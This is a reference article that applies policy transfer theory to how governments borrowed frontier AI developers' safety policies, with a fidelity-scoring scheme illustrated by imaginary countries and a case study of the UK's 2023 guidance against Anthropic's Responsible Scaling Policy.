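# Policy transfer theory and government adoption of frontier AI safety practices

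## What is policy transfer, and what could governments borrow from AI developers?

Policy transfer is the use of knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas from one setting to make policy in another. Political scientists developed the concept to explain how governments come to adopt laws, programmes and agencies that others already have. In September 2023, companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, began publishing safety policies for their own models. A typical policy names in advance the dangerous abilities that would call for stronger protection, sets out tests for them, and commits the company to further safeguards if a model has one. Governments then began to put similar provisions into guidance, standards and law. How much they took from the companies, and why, is a question about policy transfer, but an unusual one because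 the original policies came from firms.

### Transfer, lesson-drawing and diffusion

Many studies start from the definition of policy transfer in *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000). Transfer happens when people use knowledge of policies, administrative arrangements, institutions or ideas from one political setting, past or present, to develop them in another. The definition covers ideas as well as statutes, and borrowing can be voluntary or coerced. A finance ministry that chooses to copy a foreign tax and a debtor government that adopts the same tax as a condition of a loan both count. Benson and Jordan (2011) credit an earlier review by Dolowitz and Marsh, from 1996, with helping to turn scattered work on policy transfer into a distinct research subject.

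Lesson-drawing is a narrower concept than policy transfer. In *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, Rose (1991) asked under what circumstances, and to what extent, a programme that is effective in one place can transfer to another. In Rose's account, policymakers normally look for new knowledge only when they are dissatisfied with the status quo. They then scan programmes in effect elsewhere and finally estimate what would happen if they adopted one.

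Research on diffusion looks at many governments together. In *Introduction*, which opens a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's own, sometimes through international organisations or private actors. They set out to reject the hypothesis that each government decided independently.

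Researchers who study lesson-drawing ask whether a programme that works in one place would work in another. Those who study policy transfer trace how particular people came to use outside knowledge, willingly or under pressure, while those who study diffusion look for the pattern of adoption across a whole population of governments.

Marsh and Sharman (2009), in *Policy diffusion and policy transfer*, argue that a full explanation needs both the pattern of adoption and a tracing of the process behind it. Stone (2001), in *Learning Lessons, Policy Transfer and the International Diffusion of Policy Ideas*, observed some disagreement over which term includes the others. Dolowitz and Marsh treat lesson-drawing as the voluntary part of transfer. This suits AI policy, where it would be rash to assume from the start that governments chose freely.

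All three approaches have to account for similar policies that arise without any contact. *Transferência e aprendizagem*, a later review of the field, faults diffusion studies in particular for having few ways to tell whether similar policies spread or arose by coincidence, a difficulty known as Galton's problem. For example, two governments that fear biological weapons may each write a rule about AI and biological weapons without having read anything by an AI company. A shared worry is therefore weak evidence of transfer, and a shared mechanism, with the same trigger and the same consequence, is better evidence.

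### What can move from one setting to another

In *Transfer Agents and Global Networks in the ‘Transnationalisation’ of Policy*, Stone (2004) draws on Dolowitz to list what governments can borrow, including policies, institutions, justifications, attitudes and ideas, and negative lessons. For AI, it helps to divide policies further into goals and the instruments that serve them. Most of the examples here come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve company policies with recent rules from the European Union and California. METR is a non-profit group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

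- Goals. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, aimed its first policy at catastrophic risks, giving as examples thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law on frontier AI developers, has a similar goal with a much lower bar: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
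- Instruments. The central one is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that triggers further safeguards when a model reaches it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.
- Institutions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an internal safety advisory group that reviews and approves the company's accounts of how a model might cause severe harm. A government could put a comparable function outside the company, for instance in a safety institute, a government-backed body that tests and studies advanced AI models.
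- Ideas. A government may accept that safeguards should depend on what a model is able to do, rather than on its size or the sector that uses it, and still write thresholds quite unlike any company's.
- Negative lessons. xAI, the developer of Grok, made it a condition of release that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. An official who finds that bar too low might conclude that companies should not choose their own pass marks.

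### The developer template

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind came next with its Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies and found nine elements that recur among them. Together, these elements make up the developer template.

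| Element | What the company sets out | Policies containing it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Controls on access and on the model itself, to prevent misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will stop releasing a model because safeguards are not ready | 9 |
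| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model for the same reason | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When tests take place, such as during training and before and after release | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external checks that the company follows its policy | 12 |
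| Updating | How and when the company will revise the policy | 12 |

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry shows how the parts depend on each other. A model reaches it if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have suitable security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys it. At the next level, "Critical", a model could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release.

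The remaining elements make that rule work in practice. Full elicitation is needed because a badly prompted model may look harmless when it is not. Testing follows a schedule because a single test before training has finished may miss an ability that appears later. Weight security matters because the weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who copies them can run it without the company's controls. The halting conditions apply when the ability appears before the safeguard is ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, describes the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment in that situation as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Accountability and updating apply to the whole policy, because someone has to check that the company follows it and the thresholds will need revision as the science changes.

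Small differences in wording can greatly change a biological threshold. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline. Amazon measures it against other publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. If freely available tools keep improving, Amazon's baseline may rise with them, and a model that would have met the threshold one year might not meet it the next. A government that borrowed Amazon's wording would get a different rule from one that borrowed OpenAI's, though both could fairly say they had adopted a biological threshold.

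The counts in the table also show that some companies follow the template only loosely. By METR's tallies, six policies contain all nine elements (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati firm), while Cohere's contains four. Only three elements appear in all twelve policies: deployment mitigations, accountability and updating. These are also the least distinctive, since almost any corporate risk policy would contain something similar. Capability thresholds, which give the other elements their purpose, are missing from the policies of South Korea's Naver, Canada's Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA, although every policy METR studied for its first edition, in August 2024, had them. The template thus lost some of its core as it spread among companies, apart from anything governments did with it.

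Checking only whether a safety policy includes a given element is a crude measure. METR credits xAI with thresholds, but xAI's threshold for biology and chemistry is that its model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This tests a safeguard, the model's refusals, rather than what the model could do for someone who got past them.

METR also states that it introduced the concept of such policies in 2023, so it is not independent of what it helped to design. But its list reproduces the companies' wording, so readers can check most of its judgements. The list is partly out of date, because METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the index in METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

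### A company as the source

Dolowitz and Marsh wrote about knowledge moving between political settings, and a company is not obviously one. The case for using their theory anyway rests mostly on Stone's work. Stone criticized researchers for concentrating on officials and pairs of states, when think tanks, consultancies, foundations and business groups also carry policy across borders. She noted that business's role in setting standards was already well established, and that both green and business groups had promoted voluntary agreements and ecolabels in European environmental policy. She had stated in an earlier paper that transfer occurs between the private and public sectors.

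She distinguishes soft transfer, the spread of norms and broad ideas, from hard transfer, the movement of instruments and practices through legislation, regulation and formal decisions. Private bodies are often good at soft transfer, but hard transfer is more the work of officials. Private bodies cannot complete the process alone because they need governments or international organisations to put a policy in place. This describes Anthropic's position in 2023 quite well. It could bind itself, and it told the British government that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies, but it had no power to make them do so.

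Still, much of Stone's argument concerns carriers, who take what they have learned from one government to another. METR fits that description better than Anthropic does. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also belongs to a consortium of the American standards agency NIST, is partnering with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Page (2000), in *Future Governance and the Literature on Policy Transfer and Lesson Drawing*, calls people who pick out a practice and persuade others to adopt it policy entrepreneurs. Anthropic also promoted a policy to governments, but it was one Anthropic had written for itself.

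The nearest precedent in Stone's material is probably the "new public management", a set of business-style methods that large consulting firms helped sell to governments from the late twentieth century. The theory fits borrowing from AI developers less well, because governments used those earlier methods on their own departments, while a government that borrows the developer template uses it on the company that wrote it.

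This gives the source an interest in what the borrower takes. A company may propose rules that it already meets, and if the state then extends them to every competitor, complying no longer puts the company at a disadvantage. The company may also believe that the rules prevent disasters. Both motives lead to the same submissions and public statements, so we cannot tell from the documents which one is at work. Officials also had few others to ask for advice on testing models that only the companies possessed. Simmons and colleagues list a monopoly of information or expertise as one way powerful countries shape the policies of weaker ones, and a company could hold such a monopoly too.

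A government that borrows a company's policy also has to turn commitments about what "we" will do into recommendations or requirements for others. It must then decide who sets the thresholds and who judges whether a model has crossed them. California's law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk. The EU code likewise asks each signatory to define its own tiers. In both cases, public authorities adopted the duty to have thresholds but left the choice of thresholds largely to the companies. The older literature contains little about transfers in which the source keeps writing part of the policy after the borrower has adopted it.

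The other difficulty is a lack of results. In Rose's account, policymakers study programmes in effect elsewhere. Page is stricter and counts only the transfer of practices already in operation in another jurisdiction, not of ideas that nobody has applied. Otherwise, he remarks, the Russian Revolution might count as a British, German or Belgian transfer, depending on the nationality assigned to Marx's ideas. In the autumn of 2023 the AI policies barely passed this test. In an update dated 26 October for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described its Preparedness Framework as still under development. Anthropic's policy was then five weeks old, and the company had presented it as an initial form that would evolve.

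Dolowitz and Marsh's definition covers this case because it includes ideas, while Rose's covers it only with some stretching, if at all. According to *Transferência e aprendizagem*, drawing lessons from a working programme is attractive because it reduces both the cost and the risk of devising a new one. Governments that borrowed in 2023 could save some of the cost, but they could not know whether they were reducing the risk, because no one had yet seen the policies work or fail. This objection is weaker for the EU code and the Californian law, both finished in 2025, because the first policy had by then been in force for about two years.

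### Direct and relayed transfer

Company ideas can reach a government by two routes, one of which is direct transfer, where officials take them from the developer. Anthropic's text for the British government and OpenAI's summit update are both channels for direct transfer, and the developers plainly hoped officials would read them. Anthropic wrote in the 2024 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that risk governance should be "exportable".

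In relayed transfer, one government or an international summit takes up the developers' ideas, and other governments borrow them from the resulting document. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, for example, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more have joined since. An official in another country could work entirely from the Seoul commitments or British guidance, without reading anything by Anthropic.

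The text that officials worked from affects what one can infer from an omission in their policy. Suppose a country's guidance includes capability thresholds but no provision for halting development. If its officials worked from Anthropic's policy, they left that provision out, and one can ask why. If they worked from a summit text that had already omitted it, they may never have had to decide whether to include it. An intermediate text can also add provisions, and a government that reads several texts at once may combine them, which Stone regards as a common origin of hybrids.

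Researchers need dates, shared phrases, citations and records of who met whom to tell the routes apart. Page warns that such evidence is often circumstantial, because an official who knew of a foreign model may not have used it. He also notes, following the political scientist Colin Bennett, that governments sometimes cite foreign examples to justify decisions they have already made.

Governments also influence developers' policies, which makes it harder to trace the source of ideas in later government texts. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, for models that fall under the EU's AI Act. It uses the law's thresholds for computing power, which the Preparedness Framework does not, and the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. If a later government text resembles an OpenAI policy, the shared wording may have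 come from the EU.

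## How can one tell a copy from an emulation, a hybrid or an inspiration?

Even when it is known which document officials worked from, one must still establish how much of it they kept. Political scientists usually describe the degree of transfer with five categories that Richard Rose set out in 1993. Page arranges them on a scale from copying, where a government adopts a whole programme, to inspiration, where a government builds its own policy on an idea it found elsewhere. Adaptation, hybrid and synthesis lie in between.

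### From five categories to four

The four categories of copying, emulation, hybridization and inspiration are enough for government texts on AI. Emulation is what Rose calls adaptation. Hybridization covers both his hybrid and his synthesis. Benson and Jordan's *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?* explains that Dolowitz and Marsh merged these two to cover any policy whose elements come from different settings. Little is lost by merging them, because a reader of a finished document can often see that it has several sources but seldom how thoroughly its drafters blended them.

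Rose, by contrast, listed seven categories in 2005: photocopying, copying, adaptation, hybrid, synthesis, disciplined inspiration and selective imitation. Such fine divisions are hard to apply to a company's policy. No government could photocopy one, for instance, because it would at least have to change "we will" to "developers should". *Drawing a lesson*, a chapter of Rose's 2005 handbook, treats a model of a foreign programme as the starting point for designing one that can work at home, rather than as something to photocopy. Being near the inspiration end of the scale therefore does not mean that a transfer has failed.

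By 2000 Dolowitz and Marsh had added non-transfer as a category. Readers need it too, because without it they would have to classify every government text on AI as some degree of borrowing, even those written without any.

| Category | Rose's term | Wording and structure | Named sources | Triggers and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copying | Long shared phrases; the same parts in the same order | Usually one, though drafters may not name it | Both kept, with small changes |
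| Emulation | Adaptation | The same parts, largely reworded | One main source | Kept in kind, but with different levels, deadlines or responsible bodies |
| Hybridization | Hybrid, synthesis | Parts that match different documents | Several | Some from the template, others from elsewhere |
| Inspiration | Inspiration | Little beyond a shared vocabulary | Perhaps a mention in a foreword or speech | New triggers, or no consequences at all |

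The signs can conflict. Suppose a ministry reproduces OpenAI's biological threshold almost word for word, then adds only that developers "may wish to consider appropriate measures". The wording looks like a copy, but reaching the threshold no longer obliges anyone to do anything. Triggers and consequences should count for more than wording here, so the text is closer to inspiration.

A changed trigger is also ambiguous, because the drafters may have adjusted it to local conditions or misunderstood the original. Page mentions Rudolf von Gneist, who held up English local government as a model for Germany but interpreted it eccentrically in places. A policy can also change category over time. Page expects an imported policy to look most foreign at first and less so as established institutions reshape it, so any judgement should refer to a dated version.

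Software can help detect shared wording. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), which compares what American states tell schools about AI, counts the exact strings of five, eight and ten words that each pair of documents shares. It also uses a language model to find sentences with nearly the same meaning. One of its examples of copying involves the guidance of West Virginia and Utah and a template from TeachAI, an education initiative outside the state governments. The counts show that two documents share a phrase, but not which had it first. Longer strings are better evidence of copying, since a short phrase such as "the risks and benefits of" could appear in unrelated documents.

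Exact text matching fails between languages. A Korean text may follow an English one closely without sharing a single string, and a translation brings in the translator's own phrases. For South Korea, China and Japan, a text's structure, triggers and consequences therefore matter more than its wording.

### An 18-point scale for fidelity

The scale below was created for this reference and is not established in the literature. A reader checks one dated version of a government text for each of the nine elements of the developer template, from capability thresholds to updating. An element scores 2 if the text keeps both its trigger (the condition that sets it off) and its consequence (what the developer must then do), 1 if the text only mentions it, and 0 if it is absent. The maximum score is 18.

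A text that replaces the template's trigger with another kind does not count as keeping it. For example, a law that requires strong security for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power scores 1 on weight security, because the template links weight security to dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold set at an unusual level still counts as kept, since companies also set theirs at different levels. "Should" scores as high as "must" because the scale measures content rather than legal force.

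Suppose the digital ministry of Norland, an imaginary country, publishes voluntary guidance. Under the guidance, developers should state in advance the levels of biological and cyber ability at which a model would need further safeguards (2 points). If a model reaches one of these levels, they should restrict access to it and filter its answers (2), and they should not release it until those measures work (2). They should test for these abilities before release and every six months afterwards (2).

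The rest of Norland's guidance is vaguer. Developers should protect model weights "in line with good practice", avoid tests that understate a model's abilities, make a senior executive responsible for safety and keep their policies under review. These four provisions cover weight security, elicitation, accountability and updating, but none has both a trigger and a consequence, so each scores 1. The guidance contains nothing on halting development. Its total score is 12.

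Another imaginary country, Osterland, passes an act of parliament that also requires developers to set capability thresholds in advance. Once a model reaches one, the developer must secure the weights and restrict access, and a regulator must forbid both release and further training until the safeguards are ready. Developers must also test "regularly" and appoint a safety officer. The act doesn't cover elicitation or the revision of company policies, but it adds five provisions that are not in the template: licences and inspections from Osterland's nuclear law, incident reports from its aviation law, and compulsory insurance and labels for AI-generated content from a neighbour's AI law.

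| Element | What earns 2 points | Norland's guidance | Osterland's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A stated level of dangerous ability leads to further safeguards | 2 | 2 |
| Model weight security | Reaching a threshold leads to stronger protection against theft | 1 | 2 |
| Deployment mitigations | Reaching a threshold leads to controls on access or on the model | 2 | 2 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Unready safeguards stop a release | 2 | 2 |
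| Conditions for halting development | Unready safeguards stop training | 0 | 2 |
| Full capability elicitation | Any test for dangerous abilities obliges the developer to draw out all the model can do | 1 | 0 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | A set date or stage of work leads to tests | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | A set date or decision leads to a check, and the result goes to someone who can act on it | 1 | 1 |
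| Updating | A set date or event leads to a revision | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 12 |

The documents have equal totals but belong in different categories. Osterland's act is a hybrid. If Norland's officials worked from company policies, their guidance is an emulation, because it keeps the main ideas and loosens the details.

The scale doesn't capture this difference because additions don't affect the score. Jaccard similarity would capture it. This measure is the number of items that two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) used it to compare registers, which are public lists of the AI systems that government bodies use. Norland's guidance contains eight of the nine template elements and nothing else, so its similarity to the template is 8/9, or 0.89.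 Osterland's act contains seven of the nine and five provisions from elsewhere, so its similarity is 7/14, or 0.50.

The documents also differ in legal form, which the two totals do not capture. A company could ignore Norland's guidance without breaking any law, while Osterland's regulator could stop it from training a model.

A total score can also mislead when the source departs from the template. A government that reproduced Cohere's four-element policy word for word could score at most 8, well below Norland, even though this would be a clear case of copying. The category should therefore rest on a comparison with the document officials worked from, if a researcher can identify it.

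All nine elements carry equal weight, so a text that has little to do with frontier AI can score 6 points on the least distinctive ones (deployment mitigations, accountability and updating). The separate scores therefore deserve as much attention as the total. It would also help to have two people score each text independently, because the line between a mention and a kept element is a matter of judgement. A gap of a point or two between countries means little.

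### What similar texts cannot prove

If Norland's officials had never seen a company policy or anything derived from one, their guidance would still score 12, but it would not be a case of transfer. *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion* (Starke, 2013) names two rival explanations that researchers must exclude before claiming that a policy spread. One is independent causation, where each government responds to its own circumstances. The other is a common shock, where an outside event moves many governments at once. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have been such a shock. Officials in many capitals then faced the same question, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release is a fairly obvious answer.

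Two texts may also resemble each other because both draw on a third. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the American government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to contain more dangerous microbes more strictly. A health ministry with long experience of those levels could devise graded safeguards for AI without drawing on Anthropic's. Similarly, two governments may write closely matching texts because both worked from the Seoul commitments.

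This difficulty is an instance of Galton's problem. *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence* (Gilardi, 2012) traces the problem to an anthropology conference in 1889, where Francis Galton argued that the customs of different societies could all originate from a single model. A comparison of those societies would then contain only one independent observation, however many societies it covered. Gilardi uses smoking bans as a modern example, because any explanation of why European countries adopted them has to allow for the influence of the American example.

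Suppose ten governments adopt capability thresholds. If each decided separately, ten groups of officials concluded that thresholds were worth having. If nine followed the tenth, perhaps only one group did, and the number of adopters would be poor evidence that thresholds are a good idea or that domestic conditions in those countries favour them.

A lack of similarity does not prove that a government learned nothing from a policy. Starke points out that governments can all learn from one policy and still diverge, because some copy it and others treat it as a bad example. A government could study Anthropic's policy line by line and still score 0 for similarity.

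Das and Guha's results show how little one can infer from similarity alone. They compared the registers on 23 possible fields, such as a system's name, the body responsible for it and its legal basis. Across 120 pairs of registers, similarity ranged from 0.21 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.53. They then asked whether registers from about the same time were more alike, which would be consistent with diffusion. Pairs of registers introduced within two years of each other had a mean similarity of 0.540, against 0.504 for pairs further apart. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly shuffled the adoption years among the registers. A gap at least as large appeared in about 18% of shuffles (p = 0.184), so they had no good evidence of convergence over time.

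They would not have taken even a clear gap as proof of diffusion. They treat clusters of similar registers as consistent with diffusion, not as a test of it, because common administrative problems, widely shared norms or a limited vocabulary for describing AI could produce the same clusters. The most similar pair, Chile and Colombia, might be a good place to look for borrowing, but their score does not establish it. The negative result is not conclusive either. If a government copied a register three years after it appeared, the pair would be grouped with those further apart in time, and its similarity would count as evidence against convergence.

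The registers also suggest which similarities are worth pursuing. All of them have fields for a system's name and the responsible organisation, which almost any register would need. Only the American one has a field for an appeal mechanism, so finding that field in a second register would be much stronger evidence of borrowing. For the same reason, a provision for halting development is better evidence that a government text derives from a company policy than a promise to keep the text up to date is.

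### Evidence that a government borrowed

Starke recommends process tracing, which means reconstructing step by step how particular people reached a decision. The value of each piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if officials borrowed than if they did not. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of governments that borrowed from a company express concern about biological weapons, as do 80% of those that did not. Finding this concern in a text would move even odds of borrowing only to 9 to 8. Suppose also that 5% of borrowers reproduce a mistake from the original, while one non-borrower in 10,000 makes the same mistake by accident. Finding the mistake would move even odds to 500 to 1. Its absence would be only weak evidence against borrowing, since 95% of borrowers would not have it either.

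Starke cites work by Sharman showing that policymakers sometimes copy legislation together with its errors. An odd detail, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological threats, can be as good evidence of copying as an error, since a ministry would be unlikely to choose that year by itself.

Dates can rule out transfer more easily than they can establish it. No one could have copied Anthropic's published policy before 19 September 2023, although someone may have seen a draft. Kurt Weyland, a political scientist whose work Starke discusses, used the order of events to help judge what caused a wave of pension reforms in Latin America. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund mostly began supporting the reforms after they were under way, so Weyland doubted that these organisations had started them.

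Citations at least show that officials knew of a document, and a citation beside a specific threshold is stronger evidence than a company's name in a foreword. Successive drafts are better still, because they can show when a provision was added, what it replaced, and whether it appeared just after a meeting with a company.

Staff who change organisations may bring their previous employer's rules with them. Page recounts how Japan, in the nineteenth century, hired British technicians to introduce the telegraph and asked them to write its operating regulations. They reproduced the organisation of the British telegraphs as closely as possible. A safety institute that hires from AI companies might likewise reproduce those companies' rules, but a researcher would need to know who drafted what to confirm it.

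The evidence in another of Page's cases is much weaker. Sir Peter Kemp knew how Sweden organised its government agencies, and a later account took this to mean that he had probably borrowed from Sweden when he set up Britain's Next Steps agencies.

Officials' own statements can connect what they knew to what they did. In Bolivia, Helga Salinas, the finance ministry's budget director, heard a conference speech by José Piñera, the designer of Chile's private pension system, and kept talking to him over lunch. She later called the encounter a turning point, and extensive consultation with Chilean experts followed. Starke counts this case, which comes from Weyland's interviews, as "smoking gun" evidence. Officials in Brazil and Costa Rica also studied the Chilean model, but less radical proposals won there. Few cases are as clear as Bolivia's, partly because, as Starke warns, policymakers who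 want credit for a reform may hide or rename what they borrowed.

Process tracing can show that officials borrowed a policy without showing why they did. Starke quotes Lee and Strang's objection about Australia, which drew on a British programme of public sector reform. Its officials might have looked to Britain because of colonial heritage, close economic and political ties, or economic competition, and more detail about the British programme would not tell us which.

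### Is the concept too broad to test?

Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, doubt that transfer is a distinct activity. They argue that lesson-drawing is very similar to conventional accounts of rational policymaking, and Rose's policymakers do behave much like the rational officials described in textbooks. Lodge and James find policy transfer even harder to separate from other forms of policymaking. Dolowitz and Marsh define it so broadly that almost any official's work would include some of it.

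Benson and Jordan are more sympathetic to the concept, but they concede much of this. They write that by 2011 almost any transfer of knowledge, positive or negative, could count as policy transfer. They warn against stretching the concept until it "reveals less and less about more and more".

Naming a narrow template answers part of the objection because it makes the claim of transfer testable. The claim that a ministry used knowledge from elsewhere could hardly be false, but a researcher can check whether it took its capability thresholds and halting conditions from Anthropic's policy of September 2023. That claim would be false if the ministry's text lacked those elements or predated the policy, or if drafts showed that officials took them from another source.

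Lodge and James could reply that a testable claim about a document is still not a theory of a distinct kind of policymaking. A ministry that reads several company policies and keeps only what suits it may be doing ordinary policymaking. That seems right, and it is a reason to use the four categories to describe what governments kept, not to explain why they kept it.

The template is also less useful for identifying inspiration than the other categories, because an inspired policy by definition retains little of the original. A low score is equally consistent with inspiration and non-transfer. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a draft or an interview, and without it, non-transfer is the safer classification.

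## How closely did the United Kingdom's 2023 guidance follow Anthropic's policy?

Britain is the best-documented case of a government adopting a developer's safety policy. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, 38 days after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect and five days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote it for the few companies at the frontier of AI and for people trying to understand those companies' policies. Its opening chapter, on "responsible capability scaling", resembles Anthropic's policy in both its name and how it works, but most of the other chapters' content came from other sources.

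### Where the nine processes came from

The guidance describes nine processes. Six cover subjects on which many leading companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. These are testing models for dangers, sharing information about them, protecting model weights, letting outsiders report vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated content, and researching the risks of AI. British officials suggested two more, monitoring for misuse and checking training data for material that could give a model dangerous abilities. The ninth process, capability scaling, belongs to neither group.

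Officials did not name a source for the chapter, which mentions no company and has no footnotes. The introduction credits companies, academics, research institutes and civil society only in general. But the circumstances suggest that the source was Anthropic. At the government's request, six companies published their safety policies on the same day as the guidance. Fifteen researchers then reviewed those policies in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence) and found that only Anthropic had a finished scaling policy. Google DeepMind was still preparing one, OpenAI had announced a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" but not released it, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's.

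The other possible source is METR's description of responsible scaling policies, published on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. Officials could have learned the same mechanism from either text or both, and it is unclear from the finished guidance which they used.

The government and the companies were in contact before publication, which makes the order of events harder to establish. Anthropic's submission to the government had the same title as the British chapter, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, although the two appeared on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also thought that Anthropic had misunderstood what the government meant by data controls, thinking the phrase covered only users' data. Both details suggest that the companies were responding to headings officials had already sent them. Officials wrote that they had worked with companies throughout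 the drafting, so they may have seen company drafts. The 38 days between the publication of Anthropic's policy and the British guidance are therefore a poor guide to when officials first read about scaling policies.

### What officials kept, added and dropped

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, which *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes. A chess program, which poses no risk of catastrophe, would be at ASL-1. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2, the level for systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving unreliable information about biological weapons. A model would reach ASL-3 if it had low-level autonomous abilities or substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had only tentative criteria for ASL-4.

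Each level above the first had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures addressed the risk of merely possessing a model, which a thief might steal, and deployment measures addressed the risk of letting people use it.

| Feature | Anthropic, September 2023 | British guidance, October 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds set in advance | Dangerous capabilities define each level | Risk thresholds with links to dangerous capabilities | Kept |
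| Safeguards at each threshold | Containment and deployment measures | Specific mitigations, then a check on the remaining risk | Kept and extended |
| Pausing | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Prepare to pause training or reduce access | Kept, in softer words |
| Telling government | Only when loosening the policy in an extreme emergency | When a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment | Added |
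| Testable thresholds | Broad wording, such as a "significant increase" in risk | Specific observations on which different observers would agree | Added |
| External verification | Tentative, from ASL-4 | For the policy as a whole | Added at all levels |
| Numbered levels | ASL-1 to ASL-4, with room for more | None | Dropped |
| Testing intervals | Every three months and after every fourfold increase in computing power | Checkpoints that the company chooses, and "regular intervals" after release | Dropped |

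British officials kept the core of Anthropic's policy, in which a company decides in advance what would count as too dangerous, ties safeguards to that point, and goes no further without them. They also kept some of the reasoning behind it. They warned that even possessing some models may be dangerous, because a company may be unable to stop someone obtaining the weights, and suggested that security controls might have to be in place before a company's own staff used such a model. Anthropic's containment measures rest on the same reasoning. Officials who started from ordinary product safety, which mostly concerns goods on sale, would have been less likely to arrive at it, so it is fairly good evidence of borrowing.

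Anthropic's policy had two sets of safeguards. The British guidance developed the idea further by listing five stages at which a company might need safeguards: continued training, small-scale use (such as within the company), large-scale release, the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible release (such as publishing the weights). Under the guidance, companies should try small, reversible steps before large or irreversible ones.

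Officials also changed the trigger. Anthropic's levels depend on what a model can do, while the British thresholds are defined by the results of a risk assessment that takes account of a company's existing safeguards. In principle, a model able to help with a biological attack could reach one of Anthropic's levels but stay below a British threshold if its filters were good enough. Officials probably did not intend this. They wanted thresholds to be linked to dangerous capabilities, and later in the same chapter they called them "capabilities thresholds".

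The United Kingdom's guidance includes a commitment to pause, though it doesn't call it one. Companies commit to take certain steps in development or deployment only if specific mitigations are in place. A later passage in the same chapter looks weaker than Anthropic's policy because it asks companies only to "make preparations" for a pause, but it concerns how to make a pause practicable, for example by warning customers that they might lose access and planning for the disruption. Anderson-Samways and colleagues valued the same kind of preparation in Anthropic's policy, reasoning that a company unprepared for the consequences of a pause will be less willing to begin one.

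The clearest addition in the British guidance is that companies should tell the authorities whenever a model meets a threshold, explain what they propose to do about it, and report again before deployment. Anthropic's policy mentioned governments in only one situation. If a rogue state or similar actor were scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions after consulting the authorities. A government that wants to know about dangerous models needs a notice requirement, which a company writing rules for itself can do without.

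The demand for testable thresholds is less firm than the table suggests. Officials wanted observations so specific that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. But they conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any set of tests to detect every risk reliably, and suggested that companies also use expert forecasts and unexpected findings. They also proposed buffer thresholds, set low so that safeguards are in place before a model reaches the level that matters. Anthropic's policy had something similar in its tests for warning signs of the next level.

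Officials added an example of a criterion for accepting risk: reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase long used in British health and safety regulation. The British chapter also covers all plausible and consequential risks, while Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes. The chapter's example of a threshold is a significant increase in cyberattacks or fraud.

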